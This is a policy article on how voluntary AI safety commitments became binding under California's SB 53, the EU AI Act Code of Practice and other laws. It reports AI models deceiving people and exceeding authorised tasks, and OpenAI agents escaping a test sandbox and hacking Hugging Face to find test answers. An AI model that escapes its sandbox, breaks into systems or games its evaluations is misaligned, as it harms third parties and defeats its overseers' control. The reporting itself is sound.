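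OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that, according to OpenAI's safety chief Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. This is the clearest case of a leading company holding back a finished model because of its own safety tests. A public promise may not have forced the decision, since OpenAI cited its internal standards and not a threshold in its published framework. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

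## What changes when promises become law

Until recently, a company that broke a safety promise risked little more than its reputation. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine large developers that fail to follow their own safety frameworks, and since August, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the EU's AI Act. The Seoul promise to publish and follow a safety framework now exists as a voluntary commitment, in California law and in EU law.

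| | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | The twenty companies that signed | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models | Companies that sign, for their most capable models |
| Who checks | No official body | California's attorney general | The European Commission's AI Office |
| From when | 10 February 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later |
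| Cost of a breach | Bad publicity | Up to $1 million per violation | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, while a single violation in California costs at most $1 million.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was stricter. The 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener would have made developers assess whether their models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down. OpenAI's leaders opposed it, and eight of California's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His reason, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox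 and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security".

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on an expert report that emphasised transparency, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report on each new frontier model by the day of its release. Companies had already promised the framework in Seoul and the model report at the White House. The law also protects employees who warn of catastrophic risks and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. McKay reports in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it.

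The bill became weaker on its way through the legislature. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) summarizes an earlier version that would have required yearly independent audits from 2030 and a description of each company's tests "in specific detail". The final law requires a description of the company's approach, but no audit. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, lawmakers also lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempted misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and let companies send summaries of some risk assessments to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.

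California's SB 53 leaves most of the content of safety frameworks to the companies. They have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to an analysis for the California Assembly (2025). A company can also change its framework if it publishes and explains any material change within 30 days, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pause pledge, which the law did not require.

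New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also centres on published frameworks but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI safety law, SB 315.

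### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that logs policy changes, said OpenAI's framework therefore required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

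OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company argued the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the system card published with the model. It had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

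OpenAI may have read its framework correctly, but it resolved the ambiguity in its own favour, in a document published with the model. The dispute could now lead to a fine, whereas before 2026 it would have been about OpenAI's reputation. The outcome still depends on how clearly OpenAI wrote its own rules.

The hack of Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed another gap, this one in what SB 53 requires labs to report. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure how well its models could hack. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test answers. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents took part. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

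The law's incident rule mainly covers events that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers some dangerous deception by models, but not during the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. One of the late amendments had narrowed some categories of incident to those that actually result in harm. The public learned about the hack from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI, not through SB 53. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

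Two lawsuits over the hack draw on older and broader laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued on 29 September under California's unfair-competition law, arguing that OpenAI had broken the state's computer-crime law. It is asking for an injunction against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). A separate California law prevents OpenAI from arguing in its defence that the AI acted autonomously. LASST still has to show that the hack injured LASST itself, and it relies on the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing regulators and the public (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*). The case could fail on that point before a court considers OpenAI's conduct. OpenAI called the hack "a serious incident" but the suit "completely without merit".

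The state's own case does not face that difficulty. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August, served a subpoena in late September and sued OpenAI in mid-November. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and public-nuisance law, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The allegations are unproven, and both cases are at an early stage. If the state wins because of those assurances, a company's public statements about safety could have legal consequences even where no AI law covers them.

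### The EU Code of Practice

The EU Code of Practice is voluntary, but the law behind it, the AI Act, requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to meet certain duties, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company that signs the Code can rely on it to show that it complies. A company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it meets the same duties by other means.

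The Code's safety requirements go further than SB 53's. Signatories must give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model that poses systemic risk. They must also decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and proceed with a model only if its risks stay within that level. This puts the Seoul promise to stop into a text with legal weight, although companies still set the acceptable level themselves. The Code doesn't generally require them to publish the whole framework, so a company could satisfy the AI Office and still break its Seoul promise of transparency to the public.

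Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025. Meta declined, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and criticised the rest as harmful to innovation. Declining to sign all or part of the Code does not exempt a company from the Act.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to restrict or withdraw them, and fine companies. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how firmly it will use them.

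### The federal choice of self-regulation

The US government has instead opted for voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. They promised internal controls to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended, staff with enough power to oversee those controls, independent audits, and review by a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

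A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is following up on the accord, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that it may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards.

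The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to these:

- by 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls;
- by 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders should be able to tell whether a company has hired an auditor on time. They may learn much less about the audit itself, since it has no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Even so, the accord calls for audits, which California's legislators took out of SB 53.

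Governments elsewhere have also continued to seek voluntary promises. In the Paris Call of 9 November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, backed outside testing and ways to shut models down. But they set no shared limits on risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*).

### The argument over self-regulation

Even some lawmakers who wrote the state laws accept that companies can move faster than governments. In September 2026, Wiener and four sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws urged the labs to agree at once on a joint plan, verifiable by outsiders, to slow development. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) says that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act, but that such a pact would not replace legislation. The record partly supports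 the view that companies can move faster. Three leading labs had safety frameworks before any law required one, while California took 15 months to get from the SB 1047 veto to a law in force. But companies can also be slow to act on their promises. Six Seoul signatories still had no framework ten months after their deadline.

METR's staff worked inside OpenAI and Anthropic and found problems at both companies once they had enough access. This suggests that Trump is wrong to argue that AI models are so complex that outsiders would struggle to examine them. There is better evidence for the worry that laws will lock in immature rules. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological change had helped to make an earlier congressional report on AI legislation "obsolete". A law that prescribed Anthropic's quick biology tests would also have aged badly, since Anthropic's models now pass most of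 them. SB 53 avoids this problem because it prescribes no tests.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the White House accord "in many ways a positive step" but says it leaves questions open (Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Anthropic's argument that it could not pause alone supports Pascal's point about competition. A law that made every competitor stop at the same point could remove that excuse, but SB 53 does not require this.

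Wiener and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, also object to companies evaluating themselves. Both think SB 1047 would have helped with incidents like the Hugging Face hack, and Calvin points to its mandatory audits. METR and Redwood Research investigated that hack, but only because OpenAI allowed it, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. An auditor with a legal mandate might not have had to accept that limit. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, does not regret opposing it and would prefer a federal regulator.

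A view between these camps is that voluntary practice gives lawmakers something to write into law. The Biden administration presented its commitments as a first step towards binding rules, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the 2026 accord as "a start". SB 53 did develop this way. According to FPF's *California’s SB 53*, Newsom then called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois then passed laws of their own.

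But such a law may enforce only what companies choose to write. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, says SB 53 requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex supports his view. The law may even reward vagueness, because a company that says it "may" use a safeguard, as xAI did, is harder to find in breach than one that says it will. The EU reduced this problem by having independent experts draft a common text instead of letting each company write its own.

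### What the public thinks

Americans were sceptical of AI companies well before the incidents of 2026. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reported that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, but 62% had as little confidence in the government to regulate it effectively.

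In a 2025 survey of 3,128 adults, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 80% said it should. The survey was done for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Gallup asked people to consider slower development but not the possibility that the rules might work badly, which many people seem to expect, judging by the Pew answers.
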